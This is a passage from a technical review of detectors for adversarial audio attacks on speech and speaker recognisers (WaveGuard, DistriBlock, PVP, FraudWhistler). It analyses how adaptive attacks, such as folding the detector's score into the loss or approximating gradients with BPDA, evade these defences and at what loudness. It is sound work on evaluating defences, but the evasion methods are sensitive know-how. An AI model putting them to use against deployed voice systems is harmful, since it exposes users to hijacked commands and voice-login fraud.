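| Down- and up-sampling | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Quantisation | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Shelf filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 0.97 |
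| LPC | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The fixed-attack AUCs differ by 0.01, which is well within sampling error, while the adaptive-attack AUCs range from 0.11 to 0.97. A developer who had only the fixed-attack results might reasonably have chosen quantisation, which is the fastest of the five transformations but had the lowest AUC under the adaptive attack.

Two of the other fixed attacks separated the transformations, but neither would have been a good guide to performance against the adaptive attack. Against the robust attack, quantisation had an AUC of 0.93, while down-sampling, filtering, mel inversion and LPC all had an AUC of 1.00. Mel inversion did best against the universal attack, but LPC had the lowest accuracy, 83%, and the same AUC as down-sampling, 0.91. Against the adaptive attack, LPC had an AUC of 0.94 and down-sampling 0.31.

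### How much distortion the attacker needs

An AUC at one distortion limit shows only whether the detector worked at that limit. It is more useful to compare how much distortion an attack needs to succeed with and without the defence, as in the re-evaluation of the temporal dependency detector.

Hussain and colleagues count a transformation as completely broken once the AUC is 0.5 or lower. Mel inversion and LPC survived the limit of 500, so they raised it to 1,000 and then to 4,000. The attack tightens its own limit each time it succeeds, and the average perturbation can therefore end up well below the starting limit. These are the averages at which each transformation broke:

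| Defence | Peak change | Multiple of the undefended figure | Loudness relative to the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 1.0 | −45.3 dB |
| Shelf filtering | 92 | 1.1 | −44.1 dB |
| Quantisation | 215 | 2.7 | −36.7 dB |
| Down- and up-sampling | 342 | 4.2 | −32.7 dB |
| LPC | 2,167 | 27 | −16.7 dB |
| Mel inversion | 2,461 | 30 | −15.1 dB |

The paper's text gives 2,479 for mel inversion, while its table gives 2,461. The difference is less than 1% and does not affect what follows.

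Shelf filtering forced the attacker to make the perturbation about 14% larger, or roughly 1 dB louder. Tramèr and colleagues found almost exactly the same increase for the temporal dependency detector. Yet shelf filtering had an AUC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99.5% on Carlini and Wagner's clips, so a defence can score almost perfectly on fixed clips while offering very little protection against an attacker who knows about it.

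Distortion also ranks the three weak transformations differently from AUC. Filtering has the highest adaptive AUC of the three, 0.45, but required the least distortion to defeat. Once an attack works, the AUC mostly reflects how stable the adversarial transcriptions are, which has little to do with how much distortion the attack needed.

For mel inversion and LPC, the AUC fell as the limit rose:

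| Distortion limit | AUC, mel inversion | AUC, LPC |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

At a limit of 500, the gap between the two is about 1.4 standard errors by Hanley and McNeil's formula (ignoring the shared clips), so it could be chance. At 1,000, the gap is nearly four standard errors. Mel inversion seems to be the stronger of the two against this attack, but the result at 500 alone would not have established that.

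The distortion figures are probably too high. Hussain and colleagues report no limits between 1,000 and 4,000, and LPC's AUC of 0.21 is far below the breaking point of 0.5, so a quieter attack might have been enough. The attack also counts as successful only when both transcriptions match the target exactly, but the detector allows a CER of up to 0.33 between them for mel inversion and 0.38 for LPC. An attacker who accepted a near match in the second transcription could use less distortion.

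#### Would anyone hear it?

Hussain and colleagues describe a peak change of 500 as fairly perceptible. The perturbations that broke mel inversion and LPC were four to five times larger, peaking at about 15% to 18% of the speech's peak. Hussain and colleagues call the perturbations needed to break the other three transformations inaudible, but they report no listening test on these clips. Their claim is doubtful because Qin and colleagues' listeners often noticed noise in clips from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

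A peak measure can also make a perturbation seem more audible than it is, as it does for the psychoacoustic attack. The adaptive attack on WaveGuard limited only the peak and did not try to hide the perturbation under louder sounds. These results don't show whether an attacker who also hid the perturbation this way would still need one that people notice. A loud perturbation protects the user only if somebody hears it, because WaveGuard compares transcriptions and does not measure loudness.

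### When failed attacks raise the AUC

At the limit of 500, mel inversion's AUC of 0.97 partly reflects the attack's failure, so it is weaker evidence of security than it appears. The attack produced the exact phrase on only 34% of the untransformed clips, and on none of them after mel inversion. Two thirds of the clips labelled "adversarial" would therefore have missed the exact phrase even on a recogniser with no detector. The average perturbation was exactly 500 because the attack lowers its limit only after a success, and it never had one.

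The failed attacks still came close to their targets. The average CER between the untransformed transcription and the target was 0.11, which is two or three wrong letters in "browse to evil dot com". Some voice assistants might still act on a transcription with so few errors, so exact match understates what the attack achieved.

We can better estimate how many adversarial clips got through from the published accuracies. Mel inversion and LPC raised no false alarms on the 100 benign clips in the fixed-attack test, and the adaptive test used the same recordings and thresholds. If the benign clips scored as before, every error in the adaptive test is a missed adversarial clip. For LPC at a limit of 500, an accuracy of 86% means 28 errors in 200 clips, so 28 of the 100 adversarial clips passed.

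A clip defeats the defence if the untransformed audio gives the target phrase and the detector lets it through. The paper doesn't report how many clips met both conditions, but the two totals set limits on the overlap:

| Transformation | Limit | AUC | Exact phrase | Passed the detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel inversion | 500 | 0.97 | 34 | 9 | 0 to 9 |
| LPC | 500 | 0.94 | 43 | 28 | 0 to 28 |
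| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 0.92 | 53 | 32 | 0 to 32 |
| LPC | 1,000 | 0.77 | 72 | 55 | 27 to 55 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 0.48 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 0.21 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The fourth row is the most informative. With a limit of 1,000, 72 clips gave the exact phrase and 55 passed the detector, so at least 27, more than a quarter of the recordings, did both. The paper correctly gives the success rate after transformation as 0% for this test, but that rate counts only clips whose second transcription is the exact phrase. To pass the detector, the second transcription only has to be close enough to the first. The 0% therefore doesn't mean that LPC stopped every attack at this distortion.

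For mel inversion at 500, failed attacks can't explain the whole result. An AUC of 0.97 means that about 300 of the 10,000 benign-adversarial pairs are in the wrong order. Even if all 300 involved the 34 clips that gave the exact phrase, the AUC on those clips alone would be 1 − 300/3,400, or about 0.91, so the detector did separate working clips from ordinary speech. The AUC doesn't rule out that a better search would have found clips at the same loudness that also survive mel inversion.

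### The weak adaptive test on LPC

Hussain and colleagues give an unusually clear example of how much the quality of the search matters. Their first adaptive attack on LPC computed gradients as though LPC returned the audio unchanged, a shortcut also used by BPDA+EOT, the weaker of the two adaptive attacks on neural codecs. The shortcut was enough to break quantisation and filtering at low distortion.

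The adaptive attack failed against LPC. The detector had an AUC of 1.0 and an accuracy of 100% at perturbation limits of both 2,000 and 16,000, and at 16,000 the perturbation is about as loud as the speech. Taken at face value, this is a perfect score against an attacker who knows the defence completely and has almost no restriction on loudness.

Two results show that the problem was the attack. Raising the limit eightfold made no difference, and a similar failure had made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious of the combination attack. The clips also failed to produce the target phrase before any transformation, with an average CER of 0.31 to 0.34 against it. On an undefended recogniser, the same kind of attack gets the phrase exactly right every time with a peak of only 81.

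Hussain and colleagues took the failure as a reason to design a stronger attack, which estimated LPC's effect on the audio accurately. Three of their tests on LPC used perturbations of about the same size:

| Attack | Peak change | CER to target, untransformed | CER to target, after LPC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clips, amplified | 2,000 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| First adaptive attack | 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
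| Improved adaptive attack | 2,167 on average | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The clips in the first row are the amplified ones from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which took no account of LPC. The first adaptive attack did worse than these fixed clips even at fooling the recogniser. Both adaptive attackers knew the same things about the defence, but the first left LPC with a perfect AUC, while the second reduced it to 0.21. If the study had ended with the first, LPC would have appeared unbreakable even though it had been tested against an adaptive attack.

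The shortcut's results also show why one adaptive attack can't rank several defences. It worked on quantisation and filtering, needed high distortion against down-sampling and failed on LPC. A study that used it against all of them would have mainly measured how well the approximation suits each transformation.

Results are similar in speaker recognition, where a system identifies who is talking. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) re-examined transformations that earlier work had tested only against a few non-adaptive attacks. Most of them became ineffective once the attacker adapted, but BPDA, the family of methods to which the shortcut belongs, could not break some forms of audio compression. Given the earlier results for LPC and for the neural codecs that Prescott and colleagues tested, this is weak evidence that those forms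 of compression are strong defences, because BPDA's approximation may just be a bad one for them.

### Are perceptual transformations stronger?

Hussain and colleagues conclude that a transformation is harder to defeat if it rebuilds the audio from a perceptual representation, which mainly keeps what matters for understanding speech. A perturbation survives only if it changes the mel spectrogram or the LPC coefficients, and they argue that either is hard to change quietly. They recommend mel inversion for products that serve the public because it caught the most adaptive clips at very low false positive rates. By the count above, it caught 91 of 100 at a limit of 500 with no false alarms, and LPC caught 72.

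They also suggest why speech might differ from images, where adaptive attacks have broken most defences of this type. An attacker targeting an image classifier has to preserve only one label through the transformation, while a speech attacker has to preserve a whole sequence of letters. In DeepSpeech, the prediction for each frame also depends on other frames.

Mel inversion and LPC took more than six times as much distortion to break as the other three transformations, but perception may not be the reason. Both methods also discard part of the waveform and replace it. Mel inversion uses guessed phase, and LPC uses random noise. Either the perceptual representation or the replacement could disrupt the perturbation, and the results can't show which because both methods combine the two.

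MP3 compression is a useful check because it also relies on a model of human hearing. When Prescott and colleagues used BPDA+EOT to attack Whisper through MP3, with a perturbation peak at 1% of the speech peak, the WER was 104.7%, compared with 9% to 11% for the three neural codecs. Ordinary PGD of the same size gave 82.1% with no defence. A perceptual representation therefore does not guarantee resistance, although this was an untargeted attack on transcription, not on a detector.

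A stronger adaptive attack may also have been possible. A peak of 81 is enough to make an undefended recogniser output the phrase every time, yet with a limit of 500 the attack on mel inversion succeeded on only 34% of clips. Some loss is expected when a search has two conflicting goals, but Hussain and colleagues gave the goals equal weight throughout, and a different balance or a longer search might have done better.

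WaveGuard's performance also depends on the target phrases. When Wu and Rajan used targets close to the original sentences, its AUC was 0.67, even though the attack wasn't adapted to the detector. Mel inversion and LPC both scored higher than that against the adaptive attack at limits of 500 and 1,000. An adaptive attacker using similar targets would presumably need less distortion than the breaking points in the table, but Hussain and colleagues didn't test this. They also ran no adaptive attack on Lingvo.

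### Later work

Wu and Rajan tested WaveGuard independently, but their test was not adaptive. No outside team seems to have published an adaptive attack on WaveGuard's mel inversion or LPC, so the claim about perceptual transformations still depends on a single attack by the defence's own designers. Yang and colleagues' claims for the temporal dependency detector were in the same position until 2020.

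Tramèr and colleagues evaded detectors based on temporal dependency every time, and WaveGuard's own designers broke all five of their signal transformations at some level of distortion. Later papers have sometimes still treated the robustness of such detectors as settled. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) credit both kinds with state-of-the-art results on strong adaptive attacks.

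Kühne and colleagues also criticise the earlier tests for using only 100 recordings. Their own detector is a useful comparison because it applies WaveGuard's rule on a larger scale. It replaces the transformation with a diffusion model, a network that adds a little noise to a clip and then removes it, and compares the CER before and after. They attacked 900 Common Voice sentences with Carlini and Wagner's method. The AUC was between 0.89 and 0.92, depending on sentence length. The detector caught 94% to 98% of the adversarial clips, but it also flagged 19% to 24% of the benign ones because the cleaning garbled ordinary speech too.

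Failed attacks affect these figures too. The attack produced its exact target on 71% of the short sentences, 91% of the medium ones and 94% of the long ones, and the test set appears to include every clip, including the failures. The AUC was highest, at 0.92, for the short sentences, where attacks failed most often. This may be a coincidence, since sentence length affects the score in other ways, but a separate AUC for the successful clips would have settled the question. Kühne and colleagues report no adaptive test.

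WaveGuard's weaker transformations remain in use as benchmarks. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) compares its method with WaveGuard's quantisation, down-sampling and LPC, adapted to protect synthetic-speech detectors. An adaptive attack broke the first two in 2021 with perturbations of no more than 342 on the 16-bit scale, so outperforming them is a low bar for a new defence.

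## DistriBlock: five attacks, seven recognisers and a false-alarm limit

DistriBlock, which Pizarro and colleagues released in 2023 and revised in 2024, needs only one transcription of a clip, whereas the temporal dependency detector and WaveGuard compare two. It measures the recogniser's confidence in its output, on the theory that attacks lower that confidence. Pizarro and colleagues tested it on five fixed attacks and seven recognisers in four languages. The average AUC was 0.99 on the two targeted attacks but only 0.60 on one of the untargeted attacks.

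### Measuring how sure the recogniser is

At each time step a recogniser gives every token a probability. The Shannon entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose a recogniser has only four tokens. At one step of ordinary speech, it gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first token contributes 0.97 × 0.0305, or 0.030, to the entropy, and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 4.605, or 0.046, for a total of about 0.17. At one step of an adversarial clip, the probabilities might be 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The recogniser still outputs the first token, but the entropy is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230, or 1.28. The maximum with four tokens is ln 4, about 1.39.

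DistriBlock also uses the median, the maximum and the minimum of the probabilities. In the example, the median rises from 0.01 to 0.25. Two further measures compare each step with the next, because speech changes slowly and neighbouring steps should look alike. One is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero for two identical steps and 0.77 if the two steps in the example follow one another. The other, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is a symmetric version of it.

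DistriBlock gets one score per clip by taking the mean, median, maximum or minimum of a measure over all the steps. With six measures, this gives 24 possible scores. On a validation set, the mean over time of the median probability did best, with an AUC of 0.9872, and the mean entropy did almost the same, at 0.9871. Pizarro and colleagues were surprised by how well the median probability did and have no explanation for it. The comparisons between neighbouring steps mostly did worse.

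The simplest version of the detector fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to the scores of benign clips and flags any clip whose score is improbable under it. If benign scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a clip at 0.40 is four standard deviations away and is flagged. A clip at 0.02 is flagged too, because the rule also catches unusually low scores, which occur when the recogniser is unusually certain. A second version takes a majority vote among three to nine such classifiers. A third feeds the scores to a small neural network trained on 80 benign clips and 80 from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The network version adds about 20 milliseconds per clip, far less than a second transcription would, but the defender needs the token probabilities, which a commercial interface may not provide.

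Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, had already combined entropy with a Gaussian. They used a recogniser for strings of spoken digits and scored each clip by its highest entropy at any step. On 1,000 benign clips and 1,000 clips from a targeted form of PGD, the AUC was 0.989. They also tried three kinds of network that make several predictions for each clip, and measured disagreement among the predictions, but none of the extra measures was reliably better than entropy. They didn't try to attack the detector.

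### The same detector on five attacks

Pizarro and colleagues compared DistriBlock with the temporal dependency detector and with noise flooding, the method of Rajaratnam and Kalita. Noise flooding adds random noise to a clip and measures how much it takes to change the recogniser's output. An adversarial clip should need less, because the perturbation only works if little else disturbs the waveform. Each test used 100 adversarial clips and 100 benign ones per recogniser. These are the AUCs averaged over the seven recognisers:

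| Adversarial clips | DistriBlock, Gaussian | DistriBlock, network | Temporal dependency | Noise flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychoacoustic | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.959 | 0.902 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.953 | 0.896 |
| Carlini and Wagner, noisy benign clips | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| Kenansville | 0.898 | 0.919 | 0.783 | 0.816 |
| PGD | 0.866 | 0.796 | 0.742 | 0.796 |
| Genetic | 0.597 | 0.694 | 0.550 | 0.594 |

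The two best results are far from independent, because the psychoacoustic attack builds on Carlini and Wagner's. All the detectors did worse on the three untargeted attacks. Noise flooding did worst of all on the genetic attack, the only one its designers had tested it on.

A plausible reason is that the two kinds of attack leave the network with different levels of uncertainty. A targeted attack minimises the perturbation, so it tends to stop when the target tokens are only slightly more probable than the alternatives. Untargeted PGD keeps raising the error on the correct text, which is greatest when the network is confidently wrong, so there is less uncertainty for a detector to measure.

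The averages hide large differences between recognisers. On an English transformer, the Gaussian classifier had an AUC of 1.000 against Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.750 against PGD. On an English LSTM recogniser with a language model, the AUCs were 0.951 and 0.998. The recogniser with the best result on one attack had the worst on the other, so a developer couldn't use the results for Carlini and Wagner's attack to predict those for PGD.

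#### Noisy speech

Detection results depend on the benign clips as well as the adversarial ones. Pizarro and colleagues added background noise and room echo to the benign recordings, which raised the English transformer's WER from 3.1% to 11.9%. Noise makes a recogniser less certain even without an attack, and the Gaussian classifier's average AUC on Carlini and Wagner's attack fell from 0.989 to 0.970. Noise flooding's average AUC rose from 0.896 to 0.948, possibly because an already noisy clip can absorb more noise before its transcription changes.

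AUC fell by only 0.02, but at the thresholds that Pizarro and colleagues chose, the classifier rejected 12% of clean benign clips and 20% of noisy ones. On the Italian recogniser, the rejection rate rose from 4% to 23%.

### What the 1% limit limits

Those rejection rates are surprising, because Pizarro and colleagues say they chose each threshold to keep the false positive rate (FPR) below 1% where possible, with a true positive rate (TPR) of at least 50%. For the Gaussian classifier, they report an average accuracy of 91.6% at an FPR of 1% on targeted attacks, and 69.5% at an FPR of 49% on untargeted ones.

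In these results, "positive" means benign, so the study's FPR is the share of attacks that the detector missed. The counts in the appendix show this: the "true positives" change when the benign clips change, and the "false positives" change when the attack does. The second pair of figures would be impossible if the FPR were the share of benign clips that the detector flags. The benign clips were the same for every attack, and the thresholds came from validation clips of Carlini and Wagner's attack, so changing the attack couldn't raise the number of false alarms from one to 49.

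The rule therefore lets through at most 1% of the validation attacks, if possible, and accepts at least half of ordinary speech. It is a limit on missed attacks, and false alarms could in principle reach 50%. With the labels the usual way round, the Gaussian classifier's averages are:

| Test | Accuracy | Attacks missed | Benign clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted attacks, clean speech | 93.8% | 0.6% | 12% |
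| Targeted attacks, noisy speech | 89.5% | 0.6% | 20% |
| Kenansville | 80.3% | 28% | 12% |
| PGD | 72.5% | 43% | 12% |
| Genetic | 55.7% | 77% | 12% |

At a false alarm rate of 12%, someone who gives 20 commands a day would have two or three refused. That rate is an average, and results varied widely between recognisers. On two of the English ones, the classifier rejected none of the 100 clean clips and missed at most three from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is a very good result. On the two Mandarin recognisers and the English one with a language model, it rejected between 19 and 33 of the clean clips. An operator would need to know how many attacks the detector would catch on those three if false alarms had to stay below 1%, but Pizarro and colleagues don't report this.

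DistriBlock's choice of threshold also affected its results on other attacks. When several thresholds met the limit, DistriBlock used the one with the highest permitted miss rate, which was the closest to the adversarial scores. On the English transformer, the scores of benign clips and Carlini and Wagner's clips were far apart, and the classifier labelled all 200 clips correctly. At the same threshold, it missed all 100 PGD clips. The AUC of 0.750 for PGD means that these clips tended to look unusual, so a threshold nearer to the benign scores would probably have caught some of them.

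The neural network's accuracy on untargeted attacks calls for even more caution. It averages 69.1%, with a miss rate of only 15% against the Gaussian classifier's 49%, but the network also rejected 47% of the benign clips. In 17 of the 21 tests it rejected exactly 51 out of 100, although it had rejected between 1 and 14 of the same clips in the tests on Carlini and Wagner's attack, so its threshold must have changed. The repeated 51 suggests that the evaluators reset the threshold for each attack and allowed as many false alarms as the 50% rule permitted, even though they describe a threshold fixed in advance.

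### Does a barely changed sentence count as a missed attack?

Pizarro and colleagues suggest that the genetic attack is hard to detect because it has little effect on the transcription. On average, about 15% of its clips were transcribed without error, so the attack failed on them.

Excluding the clips with no transcription errors would still leave the Gaussian classifier with a high miss rate. It missed 537 of the 700 genetic clips across the seven recognisers, and 104 of the 700 had no transcription errors. Even if it missed all 104, it also missed 433 of the other 596, or 73%. Some of these may be harmless too. The study's main text counts errors against the recogniser's own transcription of the clean clip, but an appendix says that it used the true text. If so, some of the errors were there before the attack.

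Whether a clip with one or two wrong words is a successful attack depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker trying to make a voice assistant buy something has failed, but one wrong number may be enough to spoil a dictated medical note, although an untargeted attack can't choose which word to change. An evaluator could set a minimum amount of damage before testing, as Neekhara and colleagues did with a CER of 0.5, and report the AUC on the clips that reach it. Pizarro and colleagues report a single AUC for all the genetic clips, so readers can't tell whether the detector catches the more damaging ones.

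Weak damage can't explain the results on PGD, because that attack spoiled every sentence and the classifier still missed 43% of the clips. Pizarro and colleagues also point out that untargeted attacks are less threatening and that these clips are audibly noisy. Both points are fair, but neither makes the detector better at finding these attacks.

### An attacker who aims at the score

For the adaptive test, Pizarro and colleagues added the detector's score to the quantity that the attack minimises:

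$$\ell_k = (1 - \alpha)\,\ell + \alpha\,\big|\bar{s} - s(x + \delta)\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the original attack's loss, $s$ is the score and $\bar{s}$ is the average score of benign speech. The attacker must aim for the average because the Gaussian rule also flags scores that are too low. Against a vote of several classifiers, the attack sums one such term for each. Against the neural network, it pushes the output towards "benign". Each attack started from a clip that already fooled the recogniser and ran for 1,000 steps with $\alpha$ at 0.3.

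Almost all the clips still produced the target phrase. The average accuracy of the Gaussian classifier fell to 45.4%, and the other versions ended between 49.9% and 60.5%. If the classifier kept its earlier thresholds, it still accepted 88% of the benign clips and can have caught only 18 of the 700 adaptive clips, or 2.6%. The same thresholds also explain the accuracy of 35.5% on the English recogniser with a language model, where the detector had already rejected 33 of 100 benign clips before anyone adapted an attack to it.

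The average AUC in this setting was 0.32. Scores for ordinary speech vary around their average, but the attack steers each clip's score towards that average, so the adversarial clips looked more typical than most real ones.

A vote among nine classifiers had the highest average accuracy under attack, 60.5%, mainly because it reached 90% on the German recogniser. On the English transformer it reached 50%. Finding an attack that satisfies nine scores at once is harder, so the German result could reflect a strong defence or a search that stopped too early.

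#### How loud does the attack have to be?

Pizarro and colleagues' main argument for DistriBlock is that these adaptive clips are very noisy. On average, the speech peaked 43 dB above the perturbation for Carlini and Wagner's attack but only 13 dB above it for the adaptive attack. The adaptive perturbation's peak was therefore about 30 times as large, an increase similar to the one needed to break WaveGuard's mel inversion. By the segmental measure, the noise in the adaptive clips was on average slightly stronger than the speech.

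However, they chose this attack because it weakened the detector on all seven recognisers, and it was louder than some of them required. Their appendix describes five other settings. In most of these the perturbation stayed quiet and the detector kept a high AUC, and Pizarro and colleagues conclude that an adaptive attack either fails or becomes noisy. One setting does not fit that conclusion. It aimed at two scores together, the mean median probability and the mean Kullback-Leibler divergence, and gave these results on three of the recognisers. The decibel figures show how far the perturbation's peak lies below the speech's, so higher means quieter:

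| Recogniser | Carlini and Wagner | Two-score attack | Main adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin wav2vec | 31.4 dB, AUC 0.990 | 29.8 dB, AUC 0.523 | 4.1 dB, AUC 0.375 |
| German wav2vec | 50.9 dB, AUC 0.998 | 41.7 dB, AUC 0.444 | 10.9 dB, AUC 0.255 |
| Mandarin transformer | 49.4 dB, AUC 0.989 | 35.5 dB, AUC 0.529 | 8.0 dB, AUC 0.285 |

On the Mandarin wav2vec recogniser, the attacker reduced the detector to chance by making the perturbation about 1.5 dB louder. That is close to what it took to evade the temporal dependency detector or WaveGuard's shelf filtering. On four of the seven recognisers, the AUC stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so the attack only partly succeeded. The appendix doesn't say which of the 24 scores produced these AUCs, and a defender who used a different one might have detected more of the attacks. But the claim that evading DistriBlock takes a loud perturbation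 doesn't hold for the other three recognisers.

### The filter that restored the accuracy

The main adaptive clips were very noisy, so Pizarro and colleagues added a second check. It removes frequencies above 7 kHz, applies spectral gating (a denoiser that silences frequency bands when they fall below an estimated noise level) and transcribes the clip again. If the two transcriptions differ too much, by WER or CER, the check labels the clip adversarial. WaveGuard uses the same rule with a different transformation. Adding this check loses DistriBlock's advantage of needing only one transcription.

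The check restored average accuracy to between 88% and 97%, depending on which version of DistriBlock the attack targeted. With noisy benign speech, average accuracy was between 86% and 95%. Accuracy was lowest for the Mandarin transformer, falling as low as 71% with clean speech and 69% with noisy speech.

In all six adaptive settings, the attacker optimised the target phrase together with some function of the token probabilities, but never tried to make the phrase survive the denoising filter. Because the clips were adapted only to the first check, the 88% to 97% is a result against an attack that was non-adaptive with respect to the filter.

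The figures would probably be lower against an attacker who knows about both checks. Hussain and colleagues broke WaveGuard's shelf filtering, a similar check, with about 14% more distortion. In their review of earlier work, Pizarro and colleagues note that such transformations lose much of their effect once an attacker builds them into the search. An attack on both checks would have to satisfy more conditions and might need to be louder still, but nobody has measured by how much.

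Pizarro and colleagues also tested the filter only on the noisiest clips, not on the quieter two-score attack, which most needs a second check. They don't report the accuracy of the two checks together. A system that rejects a clip when either check flags it would reject at least as much ordinary speech as DistriBlock does alone.

### Newer detectors and Whisper

DistriBlock's recognisers predate Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) tested a new detector and three older ones on Whisper. PVP runs the same recogniser in three number formats. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits, while FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits and round more coarsely. Rounding hardly affects the transcription of ordinary speech, but it can change the transcript of an adversarial clip if the target phrase scores only slightly higher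 than the alternatives.

The score is the average WER between the three pairs of transcriptions. If FP32 and FP16 agree and BF16 differs from both in half of the words, the score is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.33. Like DistriBlock, PVP identifies unusual scores using a Gaussian fitted to benign clips. PVP needs three transcriptions but no access to token probabilities.

The team trained Whisper separately in each format and attacked it with Carlini and Wagner's method and the psychoacoustic attack. On 200 adversarial and 200 benign clips, the AUCs were:

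| Whisper trained in | PVP | DistriBlock | Temporal dependency | Noise flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| FP16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| BF16 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The new detector did worst in all three rows. The temporal dependency detector from 2018 matched DistriBlock in two of them, since a difference of 0.01 is well within sampling error, although the team had to exclude clips of one or two words when testing it. Six years after Tramèr and colleagues evaded it every time, the method still scores 0.95 on a modern recogniser against attacks not designed to evade it.

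None of these Whisper figures involves an adaptive attack. The team ran adaptive attacks on detectors only with a German recogniser built on wav2vec, again trained in the three formats. They also tested two combinations of PVP and DistriBlock. The joint score uses PVP's score together with the mean entropy, and the multi-precision version uses the mean entropy in all three formats. The fixed attack had a segmental signal-to-noise ratio of 19 to 20 dB, and a lower figure means a noisier clip:

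| Detector | AUC, fixed attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Segmental ratio, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.47 to 0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.68 to 0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB |
| Joint score | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.63 to 0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB |
| Multi-precision | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.47 to 0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB |

PVP alone lowered the attack's signal-to-noise ratio by only 1 to 2 dB. The attack on DistriBlock reduced the detector's AUC to about 0.69, which weakened the detector without fully defeating it. But its signal-to-noise ratio was 14.5 dB or more, making it far quieter than the main adaptive attack in the original DistriBlock study, which had a ratio of −12 dB on a similar German recogniser. This adds to the evidence from the two-score attack that the earlier clips were louder than necessary.

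The adaptive attack had to add by far the most noise to clips to get past the multi-precision version, yet that version's AUC on the fixed attack was about the same as DistriBlock's and below the joint score's. A developer who tested only on the fixed clips would therefore have favoured the joint score. The ranking by distortion is also uncertain, because it comes from a single attack that the detector's own designers ran for 1,000 steps per clip, and the defences were compared at different AUCs.

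PVP can also be used to produce a more reliable transcription instead of to detect attacks. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested its own attack against this use, making adversarial clips on a small version of Whisper and playing them to a large version with a vote across precisions. The clips still caused many errors, although the attack was not adapted to the vote. Like the same study's test of WaveGuard, this one measured WER and not detection.

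## Defences for voice identification: FraudWhistler and later work

A speaker recognition system decides who is talking, for example to let a bank customer log in by voice. A deepfake detector decides whether a voice is real or synthetic. Small perturbations can fool both. Neither system produces transcriptions for a defence to compare, but the defence can still distort the clip and check whether the decision changes.

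A speaker recognition system turns a clip into a vector that describes the voice and compares it with a vector $e$ stored when the customer enrolled. The similarity between them usually runs from −1 to 1, and the system accepts the speaker if it passes a threshold. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FraudWhistler*, measured how far a distortion $d$ lowers this similarity:

$$DS(x) = \text{Sim}(x, e) - \text{Sim}(d(x), e)$$

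Suppose a customer's own recording scores 0.75 before noise is added and 0.65 after, while an impostor's adversarial clip falls from 0.70 to 0.25 with the same noise. The drops are 0.10 and 0.45, and a detector can use the 0.35 difference to tell the two recordings apart.

### How FraudWhistler scores a clip

Wang and colleagues measured this gap for 15 distortions, first on fixed PGD clips and then on clips adapted to each distortion, under the same perturbation limit. The table includes the transformations that WaveGuard also uses. The last column gives the extra running time as a multiple of the time without distortion.

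| Distortion | Gap, fixed attack | Gap, adaptive attack | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.006 |
| Quantisation | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| Down- and up-sampling | 0.34 | −0.09 | 0.036 |
| Filtering | 0.18 | −0.16 | 0.031 |
| Mel inversion | 0.40 | 0.48 | 295 |
| LPC | 0.17 | 0.16 | 16 |

A negative gap means the adaptive clips were more stable than real speech. Mel inversion and LPC held up, as they did in Hussain and colleagues' tests, but this only weakly confirms those results. The attack approximated their gradients with BPDA, a type of approximation that had already failed against LPC, and mel inversion's gap grew under an attack meant to shrink it. FraudWhistler leaves both out because they are slow.

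The finished detector works in four steps:

1. Make eight distorted copies of the clip. Two have added noise at different levels, two have coarser samples, and the others have compression, simulated reverberation, missing chunks of sound or missing frequency bands.
2. Run the recogniser on every copy and subtract the original clip's similarity score from each result.
3. Collect the eight differences, along with their variance, range, mean and maximum, and the gaps between the two noise levels and between the two quantisation levels.
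4. Pass these features to a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary around benign examples and flags anything outside it.

Training the classifier requires no adversarial clips, so its boundary, unlike WaveGuard's thresholds, doesn't depend on known attacks. However, the classifier does need the recogniser's similarity scores. When Wang and colleagues gave it only the accept or reject decisions, the system accepted just 31% of benign clips in speaker verification.

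The FraudWhistler paper reports that the defence adds 3.4 milliseconds to the recogniser's 179. The 3.4 milliseconds cover the distortions and the classifier, but not the time the recogniser needs to process eight more clips.

### What the 98.7% counts

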